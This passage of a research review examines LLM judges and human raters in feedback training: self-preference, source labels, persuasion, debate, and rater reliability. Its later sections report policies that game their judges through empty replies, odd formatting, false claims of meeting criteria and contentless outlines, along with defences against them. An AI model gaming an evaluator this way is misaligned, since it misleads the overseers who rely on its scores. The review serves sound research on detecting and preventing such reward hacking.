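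The reanalysis shows two mistakes that an operator repeating this test should avoid. The first is counting every choice as a separate piece of evidence. This made the own-text premium look highly significant, but the cells of the grid varied about four times as much as random sampling would explain. The second is ignoring the order of the texts. Position decided Llama 3.1 70B's choice in 72% of the pairs containing its own product descriptions, which lowered its apparent preference for them from 83% to 63%.

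The five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and they chose between items instead of grading answers. Żatuchin also runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the question is relevant to its business. But he cites newer work with a similar result, in which Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79 to 84% of the rules describing which web content they prefer.

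His data can show almost nothing about whether judges favour text from their own model family, because only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a developer. Two other 2026 studies in his review found such a preference after excluding each judge's own text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues) reports a preference of 3 to 8 points across four families of open models. *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues) reports about 7 points for GPT models and 12 for Gemma models on medical material.

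It is not settled why different models would prefer the same text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that judges score text higher when they find it predictable, whoever wrote it. Models trained on similar data should find similar text predictable, so they would share preferences even without recognising who wrote the text.

### Labels that name the author

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested models without having them write any prose. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-written sentences. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence. Each model's choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a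 selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Without labels, GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points above the rest, but most other judges also rated the strongest models' selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and how leniently each judge scored, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. Including those two raised it to 0.18 points, although the researchers found no significant self-preference among all ten judges when they used a statistical model that let the effect differ between judges. The selections contained no original prose, so the result does not show whether judges favour model-written style.

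The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, and who had actually made the selection had no detectable effect. All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised the scores of work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's.

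The label effect on overall quality was smaller for 90 research proposals that had been rewritten to reduce differences in style. The "own" label raised overall quality scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, but it lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

### Defences and their results

Withholding labels is the easiest defence, and the blind condition in Chae and colleagues' experiment supports it. An operator can prevent the label effect by keeping model names and phrases such as "your previous answer" out of the prompt. The main risk is a loop in which a model reviews its own draft, because the conversation shows that the draft is its own.

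Authorship is harder to hide in the text itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style before judging. The self-preference score of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 in the attractive style, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.4 to 5.9 in the humorous one. Some of the lost score may have come from guessing, given the results for small judges above. Because a model rewrites both answers, the method cannot remove a general preference for model-written text.

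Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five verdicts decided the winner. This reduced the bias of the most biased judges by 31.5% on average. A reduction of that size would still leave LongCat-Flash-Chat favouring its own answers by about 21 points. Asking the judge to reason before voting was less reliable, and in Roytburg and colleagues' tests it increased self-preference in Qwen models.

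Choosing a judge from another model family removes any self-preference and family preference. Based on the figures above, these could amount to anywhere from zero to a dozen points, and more for a judge like LongCat-Flash-Chat. Switching families would have made little difference in Laurito and colleagues' experiment, where judges from other developers chose GPT-4's product descriptions about as often as GPT-4 did.

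Pulling judges towards their consensus has a similar limit. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried something close to this by fine-tuning a Llama and a Qwen model on the same 200,000 conversations. Self-preference fell from 10.5 points to 2.1 in the Llama model and from 2.1 to 1.1 in the Qwen model. But these scores measure distance from a panel of other models, so they improve whether a judge gives up its own habits or adopts the panel's.

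### Why a panel keeps the shared taste

Averaging the scores of several judges does not remove a shift they all share, whether the judges are models or humans. Splitting the shift *b* in the earlier formula for a rating into two parts gives judge *j*'s score as *r*ⱼ = *q* + *s* + *u*ⱼ + *e*ⱼ, where *s* is the bonus that every judge on the panel gives to model-like prose and *u*ⱼ is judge *j*'s own leaning. Adding judges shrinks the average of the individual leanings, provided that they differ and partly offset one another, but *s* stays the same size. Replacing one judge in a panel of five with a rater who does not favour such prose removes only a fifth of *s* from the average score.

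Taking a majority vote among several judges can strengthen the bias towards model-written text. Żatuchin did not test panels, but in his study even the judge that chose GPT-4's product descriptions least often chose them 77% of the time. If five judges each did so independently, a majority would choose the model's text 92% of the time. If the five always agreed with one another, the majority would choose it 77% of the time, about twice as often as the human raters did.

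Disagreement within the panel does not reveal the shared bias *s* either, because the difference between two judges' scores is *u*ⱼ − *u*ₖ + *e*ⱼ − *e*ₖ, which does not contain *s*. The judges can therefore agree almost perfectly while all of them overrate the same prose. The same limit applies to panels that developers use to monitor training. An operator can estimate *s* only by using raters from outside the panel, such as people who judge a sample of the same answers, or questions whose right answers are known.

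## Comparing the judge with human raters on the same material

Comparing a model judge with human raters exposes tastes that model judges share, and it also shows whether the replacement helped, because a judge that explanations often mislead may still do better than the hurried raters it replaces. Hwang and colleagues tested their seven appeals only on models, and Wen and colleagues measured the effect of better arguments only on people, so neither experiment shows which kind of rater is easier to persuade.

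### What a fair comparison needs

The model judge and the human raters need the same answers, instructions and rating scale, and the tester has to know which answers are right. The human raters should have similar skill, pay and time to the raters the judge would replace. If the judge would replace crowdworkers who spend three minutes on each answer, experts with a whole afternoon are a poor substitute for them in the test.

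Each kind of rater also needs its own baseline, because models and people differ in how strictly they score. For a given cue, the quantity to compare is

*D* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) − (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

where *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the model judge's average ratings with and without the cue, and *h*₁ and *h*₀ are the human raters' averages. If *D* is positive, the cue moves the model more. A tester who compared only *m*₁ with *h*₁ would mistake a harsh judge for a resistant one. Like the rejection rates, *D* needs separate values for right and wrong answers.

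### Labels that name the source

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues came close to this design in *Label Over Logic?*, published in May 2026. They took news comments that annotators had checked for eight kinds of fallacy, such as hasty generalisation and appeal to tradition. In January 2026 they recruited 505 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that supplies study participants. Each person rated the logical accuracy of 32 comments, half of them fallacious, on a scale from 1 to 5. Depending on their group, participants saw every comment attributed to a person, an AI, a person with AI help or an AI with human help, or saw no source named. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same five conditions, with the same instructions and scale.

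People rated fallacious comments 2.40 on average with no label, 2.53 under the AI label and 2.59 under "AI with human assistance", but 3.35 under the human label and 3.37 under "human with AI assistance". Sound comments scored about the same whatever the label.

| Rater | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| People, human label | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
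| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

The 3.84 is people's average rating for sound comments across all five groups, and the models' figures are also averages over the five conditions. The human label raised people's ratings of bad arguments by almost a full point and cut the gap between their ratings of good and bad arguments by about two-thirds. People who saw this label also finished in about 25 minutes, compared with 28 for the other groups, so they may have read less carefully. In JUPE, by contrast, explanations made model judges more lenient towards both right and wrong answers.

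The label did not significantly change the gap between the models' ratings of sound and fallacious comments (there was no significant interaction between label and fallacy). Labels had a small overall effect on the ratings, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Ratings differed much more between models than between labels. Of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strictest, and GPT-5.2 gave fallacious comments the highest ratings.

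However, people who saw no label separated sound from fallacious comments at least as well as the best model did, so the models had an advantage only when the label credited a person. Raters in feedback training typically know that a model wrote the answers, and the AI label raised ratings of fallacies by only 0.13. For that setting, the result supports controlling what human raters learn about the source more than it supports replacing them.

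In Mari Oriyad and colleagues' study of explanatory and creative writing, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured texts labelled as expert or human work. Nahar and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to source labels depends on the task and the model.

People were also relatively lenient on hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while the models were relatively lenient on appeals to nature and tradition. Replacing human raters with a model could therefore reduce a policy's penalty for appealing to tradition, even if the model was better at catching fallacies overall.

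### Arguments that changed someone's mind

Persuadability can also be tested on real disputes. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark any reply that changes their mind. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (August 2026), Chen, Chen and Li collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one marked and one unmarked reply to the same post. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4o mini, read each reply separately in the role of the poster and decided whether it had changed their view.

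The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Exactly half of the replies had succeeded, so *p*ₑ is 0.5 and the models agreed with the original posters on 54% to 59% of replies.

Low agreement does not show that the models or the posters were wrong, because each mark records whether one person found a reply convincing, and another reader might match that person little better than the models did. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, which fits the shared tastes in Laurito and colleagues' data.

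Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%, yet their error rates were almost the same. An operator could therefore replace human raters with a judge that accepts far more or far fewer replies than they did, without seeing much difference in its overall agreement with them.

Chen and colleagues fitted one regression to the posters' decisions and another to the models' decisions to find which features of a reply predicted success. An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was associated with higher odds of success.

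| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio, people | Odds ratio, models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| External link | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Content not in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (narrowly not significant) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models, and the advantage was slightly larger with people. Assertively worded replies did better only with people. Replies that added new content did better with people but worse with models, which preferred replies that stayed close to the post. These are associations in existing replies, so they are weaker evidence of persuadability than a paired test. A long reply may have persuaded the reader through padding or through a better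 argument, and the regression cannot separate the two.

GPT-5.1 also sorted the replies by the kind of appeal they made. Replies that relied on emotion alone convinced the posters 42% of the time and the models 24%, but there were only about 60 of them. The 15% of replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility convinced the posters 57% of the time and the models 66%. The researchers conclude that models give too much weight to credibility. Some of the nine-point difference may reflect general leniency, since half of the models tended to accept replies that the posters had rejected.

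When the researchers asked the models to predict, as outside observers, whether the poster would change their mind, all eight became more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from accepting about 80% of replies to about 20%, but its error rate only changed from 45.6% to 46.8%, so it had become stricter but no better at telling good replies from bad ones. Kim and Khashabi also found that most models were less easily swayed when comparing two positions than when a user argued with them. The observer's role may be safer for a judge, but an operator has to check how many good answers the judge now rejects.

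### A single adviser who may be wrong

In ordinary feedback training, a rater sees an answer and anything the policy says in its favour, and has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers reproduce this in a format called consultancy. An adviser, usually a model, argues for one of two answers, and that answer is wrong half the time. The judge may question the adviser before choosing between the answers. In debate, a second adviser argues for the other answer.

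If we count choosing the other answer as a rejection, the judge's accuracy in a consultancy is

accuracy = ½ + ½(CRR − IRR)

so it depends on how much more often the judge rejects wrong advice than right advice.

The best-known experiment, which used models that are now outdated, is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). It used QuALITY, the dataset behind Wen and colleagues' reading task. The advisers were copies of GPT-4 Turbo that had read the story, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. The judges had not read the story. The researchers selected the 21 human judges from a group of 30 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

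*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both formats on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the advisers. The human judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical views. They completed 448 sessions in each format.

| Study and judge | Consultancy | Debate |
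|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7% | 70.7% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | at least 50.8% | 69.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B's consultancy figure is calculated from the 19-point gap that Rahman and colleagues report between its two scores. The lower limit for GPT-4o assumes the same gap, because no judge had a larger one.

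With a single adviser, people did better than the model judge in 2024 and better than Qwen2.5-7B in 2025. The 54% for the 2024 model judge means it rejected wrong advice only 8 points more often than right advice, compared with 56 points for people. Debate halved the gap between people and the model judge in 2024 and eliminated it in 2025. An operator who replaces human raters with models but leaves the policy as the only advocate for its own answer is therefore using the models in the format where they were weakest in these two experiments.

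Advisers also moved people a long way in the COVID-19 sessions. We calculate from the published counts that accuracy fell from about 61% before the consultancy to 37% when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, and rose to 84% when the adviser argued for the right one. These effects nearly cancelled, so average accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among participants who began with the right answer and met an adviser arguing against it, 39.5% of the mainstream group and 60.9% of the sceptics ended with the right answer.

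The study may somewhat overstate how well human raters judge debates, because the researchers chose the 51 debate participants from the consultancy group, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. GPT-4o judged arguments written by other copies of GPT-4o, and the claims were public and several years old, so some of the answers may already have been in its training data. When the researchers had it adopt the backgrounds and beliefs of real participants, its accuracy in debates rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters were also given the assumed background. It is unclear why a persona would make a judge more accurate.

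People and models did not find the same advisers persuasive. GPT-4o without a persona reached the same verdict as the human judge in only 52.2% of consultancies, about chance level, and in 67.9% of debates. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that model judges rated Claude 2.1 a much more persuasive debater than GPT-3.5, but human judges' accuracy was very similar with the two.

The 2024 experiment also tested the effect of more persuasive advisers. The researchers had the adviser write several versions of each argument and used another model to pick the most convincing. As they chose from more versions, the model judge's accuracy rose in debates but fell in consultancies, where the selection helped advisers defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. The judge also did better when it saw only the advisers' verified quotations than when it saw their arguments as well. An operator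 could therefore give the judge the evidence a policy cites but not the policy's commentary.

### Whether raters notice a swapped choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) tested how firmly raters hold the preferences they report. Fifty people recruited through Prolific chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that described it as their choice. People failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is associated with the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

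Fifteen model judges faced a version of the same trick. In each trial, the judge chose between two answers, gave its reasons, and then received a message congratulating it on choosing the other answer. Nine judges accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

These rates are not comparable with the 91% for people. The participants saw one answer and could not check what they had chosen, whereas the models still had both answers, their own choice and their reasons in the conversation. When Wu had the models state a choice without reasons, acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the fifteen, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. A fair test would let people reread their earlier choice, or show the models only the swapped answer.

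The models gave way much more often to pressure than to misinformation. When the message named their choice correctly but pushed them to change it, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across the thirteen models with valid results. Wu did not test people under the same pressure.

The 91% figure is not an error rate for human labels, because nobody swaps answers in ordinary feedback training and raters vote before giving any explanation. The result does suggest that people often have only weak preferences between unfamiliar answers, and that their written reasons are poor evidence of why they voted as they did. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels on just 56.1% of the pairs, which came from a standard human preference dataset.

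Wu then tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model by reversing some of them. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy in ranking pairs by only 0.9 points. The average difference between its scores for better and worse answers halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed. For a larger reward model, this took about 33%. Which labels were reversed mattered even more than how many. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference in quality left most of the signal intact, while reversing the 30% that were hardest to separate nearly destroyed it. Comparisons between a judge and human raters should therefore report close pairs separately, because high overall agreement can hide errors on the pairs that matter most.

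### Whether a justification helps raters find errors

A justification is useful to a rater if it makes a wrong answer easier to recognise. Zhu, Truong and colleagues tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (April 2026), using 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading each judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with the model's justification. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged all 40 answers with and without the justifications, either immediately or after some reasoning.

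| Rater | Accuracy, answer only | Accuracy, answer and justification |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Models, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Models, reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

Justifications raised the models' accuracy far above 55.0%, but that rise overstates how much they would help on ordinary questions. The researchers had chosen the answers so that a model's immediate verdict, without the justification, was right on half of them, which largely determined the 55.0%. The students were slightly less accurate with justifications, but the drop amounts to four verdicts out of 152 and may be due to chance. With time to reason, the models were about as accurate as the students on the bare answers and ten points more accurate with justifications.

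The study reports overall accuracy for this comparison, without separate rates for right and wrong answers, so it does not show whether justifications made the students accept more errors, as happened with the model judges in JUPE. The students were also more capable than many of the raters who label data for feedback training, who could not solve such problems.

In their larger experiments, Zhu and colleagues used only model raters and a measure called balanced verifiability. They divide answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification, then average the rater's accuracy with the justification across the groups. Because each group counts equally, a rater who accepts everything scores 50% however often the policy is right.

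By this measure, preference training could make errors harder to catch. The researchers gave model raters wrong answers to school mathematics problems from the small model Tulu 3.1, and kept those the raters accepted when shown no justification. When shown the justification, the raters caught 71.7% of these errors if Tulu had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, and 60.2% after DPO had trained it on preferences. Wen and colleagues had seen people struggle more with wrong answers after reinforcement learning, so the effect appears with both human and model raters. Across seven models from several developers, the more accurate ones also tended to score lower on verifiability.

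Rephrasing justifications didn't make errors easier to spot, and neither did having the model state its confidence more accurately in words. Justifications became easier to verify when the rewrite added new information, taken from a comparison with alternative solutions in mathematics or from external fact-checking for factual questions. There is evidence, then, that careful hedging does little for model raters, but there is no matched test of how people respond to the same hedges.

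### Which raters each cue sways more

Much of the evidence is indirect, and the experiments use different materials and models. A gap in the table marks a cue that the named studies tested on only one kind of rater, or on both in ways that cannot be compared.

| Cue | Swayed more | Size of the effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label crediting a human author | People | Ratings of fallacies rose 0.95 points out of 5 for people; no significant interaction for models | Nahar and colleagues |
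| Assertive wording | People, slightly | Odds ratio 1.07 for people, 1.01 for models | Chen and colleagues |
| Length | People, slightly | Odds ratio 1.46 for people, 1.36 for models | Chen and colleagues |
| Emotional appeal alone | People | Convinced people 42% of the time, models 24%; about 60 replies | Chen and colleagues |
| Credibility combined with logic and emotion | Models | Convinced people 57% of the time, models 66% | Chen and colleagues |
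| Headings and lists | Models, in a paired test | Two people chose formatted text 57% of the time, four of five models 73 to 97% | Soumik |
| Model-written style | Models | People chose GPT-4's product descriptions 36% of the time, models 89% | Laurito and colleagues |
| Single adviser, wrong half the time | Models | Accuracy 78% for people, 54% for the model judge | Khan and colleagues |
| Single adviser, wrong half the time | Models | Accuracy 60.0% for people, 51.7% for Qwen2.5-7B | Rahman and colleagues |
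| Justification for a mathematics answer | Gap | No separate rates for right and wrong answers | Zhu and colleagues |
| False report of the rater's own choice | Gap | People and models had different information | Wu |
| Explanation attached to a wrong answer | Gap | One study tested only models, the other only people | Cai and colleagues; Wen and colleagues |
| Flattery, pity and claims of consistency | Gap | Only models tested | Hwang and colleagues |
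| Pressure to change a verdict | Gap | Only models tested | Dutta and Moharir; Wu |
| Hedged wording | Gap | Only model raters tested | Zhu and colleagues |

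## What a model learns when the judge sets its reward

A test on fixed answers shows only how a judge scores patterns the tester thought to include. In training, the policy writes thousands of new answers at every step, and these can contain patterns the tester did not think of. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the judge scored 4,096 answers per step, or about 2.5 million over 600 steps. A test of 250 answers would probably miss a pattern that occurs in one answer in 10,000, but that run would have produced it about 250 times even if training had never reinforced it.

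### Why training finds what a test misses

Developers often hold a policy back with a penalty on its KL divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one it started as. If *r* is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, the policy with the highest reward after the penalty gives answer *y* the probability

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/β)

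where π₀ is the starting model. Suppose the judge gives answers with a certain pattern a bonus *b* over equally good answers without it. The odds of the pattern are then e^(*b*/β) times what they were at the start.

With a bonus of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a β of 0.01, that factor is about 22,000, so a pattern that began in one answer in 10,000 would end up in 69% of answers. With a β of 0.05, the factor is only 7.4, and the pattern would still appear in fewer than one answer in 1,000. Real runs stop before they reach this optimum, but the formula shows how a small, consistent bonus can come to dominate a policy's output.

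A single frozen judge with a weakness gives the full bonus every time, because it reads every sample. If one human rater in fifty had the same weakness, the average bonus would be 0.002, and at a β of 0.01 the odds would rise by only 22%. Averaging over human raters offers no such protection against a weakness that most of them share.

Searching for a higher score can exploit evaluation errors without changing a model's parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites prompts and keeps whichever version scores best. One of them was meant to bring a judge's ratings of code closer to reference scores. The optimizer replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder, which made the judge's output unreadable to the scoring program, so the program recorded every rating as 3 out of 5. Those 3s had a lower average error than the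 judge's real ratings (0.92 versus 0.96), so the system kept the placeholder. This is one engineer's account of his own systems, and the fault lay in the software around the judge. But it supports his main claim, that a search for higher scores selects for evaluation errors instead of averaging them out.

### Empty answers and odd formatting

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme documented case, in a set-up that should have left the judge little discretion. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference. The policy received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. In one run, the policy stopped answering the questions and wrote only a short phrase of the kind that introduces a solution, which the judge consistently accepted. The researchers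 noticed because responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply.

They then tried ten empty responses on a range of judges. Each response was an opening phrase in one of four languages, a single punctuation mark, or a blank space. The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any one response |
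|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The larger Qwen model was far easier to fool than the smaller one. Removing the question from the judge's prompt greatly reduced the problem, possibly because the judge had been solving the question itself and crediting the policy with the result. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking the majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse.

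Zhao and colleagues also retrained two judges to resist empty responses. They took 20,000 items from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and had GPT-4o mini write a new solution to each. They kept only each solution's first sentence, which usually describes the method without applying it, and labelled it wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined 180,000 items, after checking that none of the ten test responses was among them. The 7B judge accepted none of the empty responses on the questions in the table, and its verdicts on 500 ordinary answers still agreed closely with human ones (κ = 0.90).

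The extra examples explain only part of the result, because a judge trained on the original 160,000 items alone already accepted just 0.1% of the empty responses on those questions. Their benefit is clearer on a second dataset, where that earlier judge accepted several of the empty responses about 11% of the time and the new 7B judge accepted the same ones at most 3% of the time. All these rates come from fixed responses, so they don't show what a policy would learn to produce if it trained against the new judge.

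A policy can also win reward with strange formatting. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on school mathematics problems. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Its scores climbed steeply, while the policy's true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The policy had learned to add surplus brackets and made-up formatting tags. The researchers could detect the gap between score and accuracy because a simple rule could check the answers.

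### Regularization as a defence

Ackermann and colleagues argue that such tricks sit on narrow peaks of the judge's score. Real quality should change only gradually between similar answers, so where a tiny change in formatting makes the score jump, the judge is probably wrong. Their method, gradient regularization, steers the policy away from such peaks by maximising

*J* − γ‖∇*J*‖²

where *J* is the average reward, ∇*J* measures how steeply it changes as the policy's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a KL penalty, this does not tie the policy to its starting point.

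| Source of reward | Regularization | Accuracy, 0.5B policy | Accuracy, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Model judge | None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Model judge | KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Model judge | Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rule | None | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Fixed rule | Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without regularization, training against the judge left the larger policy almost unable to solve the problems. Gradient regularization prevented this and beat the KL penalty by 12 to 17 points. The policies still finished 8 to 15 points below those trained on a fixed rule with the same regularization, which is a fair estimate of how much this weak judge still reduced performance.

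The gradient also grew as the exploitation began, which could serve as a warning. But this defence works better against odd formatting than against persuasion. A judge that favours confident prose probably rewards it across many wordings, which would form a plateau instead of a peak. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could steer a policy towards a flat region where the judge is wrong, although they did not see this happen.

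### Answers that vouch for themselves

Some policies learn to tell the judge that their work is good. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the policy earned a reward only if it met all of them. Early in the experiments, the policy's answers began to include claims that it had followed every instruction. In one run, where the judge was an untuned copy of Llama 4 Maverick, the researchers asked the policy for a birthday invitation with a limit on exclamation marks. It wrote the invitation, counted the exclamation marks, and then rewrote it repeatedly without finishing.

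He et al. responded in two ways. They fine-tuned the judge on verdicts by human experts, which raised its agreement with held-out human verdicts from 0.515 to 0.728 (F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1), about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also added two criteria to every prompt, one requiring a clean answer without lengthy self-evaluation and the other requiring a complete last sentence. They report that the criteria fully solved the problem, but their evidence is a comparison of sample outputs, and they do not give the rate of self-praise before and after. In one sample, a policy trained without the criteria wrote jokes for a kindergarten class and followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met. On the researchers' own benchmark, the trained policy met every criterion for 58.1% of prompts, up from 51.4%, as judged by o3-mini, which had not set the reward.

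Wang, Shi and colleagues measured how much such claims can inflate a score. In an October 2026 paper, they trained small Qwen2.5 policies on science questions, each with its own weighted criteria, and used Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of one policy's answers as claiming to be correct or to meet the criteria. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, this policy described a derivation without carrying it out, and claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. The judge gave it full marks, but gave 0.648 to another policy's answer that supplied actual formulas.

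The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with new instructions not to give credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The average score over all 4,096 answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer lowered the average to 0.40.

In JUPE, one-sentence warnings about persuasive explanations had almost no effect, but here a change of instructions halved the score. The regrading prompt required something specific that an empty answer could not supply. A wrong answer with a detailed argument would give the judge plenty to quote, so this defence should work better against unsupported claims than against plausible reasoning.

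It is also unclear how often the stricter procedure rejects good answers. The comparison policy's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the judge regraded only the 1.7% of its answers that the search had flagged. By our calculation, those answers lost about 0.3 points on average, compared with about 0.57 for the first policy. Someone would have to read them to tell whether the lower scores were justified.

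The results are less dramatic on separate test questions, where GPT-4o mini applied a similar stricter procedure to every answer. The 7-billion-parameter policy trained in the same way as the first scored 0.815, close to the comparison policy's 0.829. GPT-4o mini may have graded more leniently, or these scores may come from an earlier stage of training, before the claims became dominant.

### How the starting point affects what training finds

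The two policies were prepared differently before reinforcement learning. The first had learned to imitate complete answers from a larger model that had seen the criteria and been told to maximise the score. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that some of those answers claimed to meet the criteria, and that the policy copied these claims and the judge then rewarded them.

The comparison policy learned through on-policy distillation. It wrote its own answers and, at each word, adjusted its probabilities to match those of the larger model, which again had seen the criteria. It never had to reproduce the larger model's answers, and it later made few such claims. In the formula above, π₀ was lower for these claims, so training had less to amplify.

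Removing the instruction to maximise the score did not protect a policy that learned by imitation. In a separate run, the larger model's instructions asked only for a complete answer based on the criteria. The policy's answers still increasingly became outlines, which listed topics to discuss and examples to give but contained no discussion or examples. One outline earned 30 out of 30 points for a question about computer storage. After 896 steps, a rule for detecting such outlines flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule can also flag legitimate step-by-step advice, but the drop in score shows that much of the credit was undeserved.

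Once such habits spread, the judge's scores also become less useful for training. The learning algorithm compares eight answers to the same prompt. At step 600 of the first run, all eight answers earned full marks from the judge on 41.2% of prompts, so only secondary terms, such as a length penalty, could separate them.

### Tricks learned against a small judge

A judge can pass a check against a stronger evaluator and still fail in training. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026, *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*) trained Qwen2.5-3B to predict the next line of an everyday conversation. Another copy of Qwen2.5-3B compared each prediction with the line a person had written and scored its similarity in meaning and the completeness of its information. Before training, the researchers checked for correlations above 0.5 on these two criteria, both between Claude Opus 4.5's scores and human ratings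 and between the small judge's scores and Claude's. They dropped two other criteria on which scores agreed poorly with human ratings.

The policy's total reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or about 1.8 if the policy could reason before answering, while its predictions got worse. One measure was the average log-probability that the policy gave to the real human line, where closer to zero is better. Two people also chose between the policy's line and the real one for 100 conversations, without knowing which was which.

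| Training | Log-probability of the real line | Share of comparisons won against the real line |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
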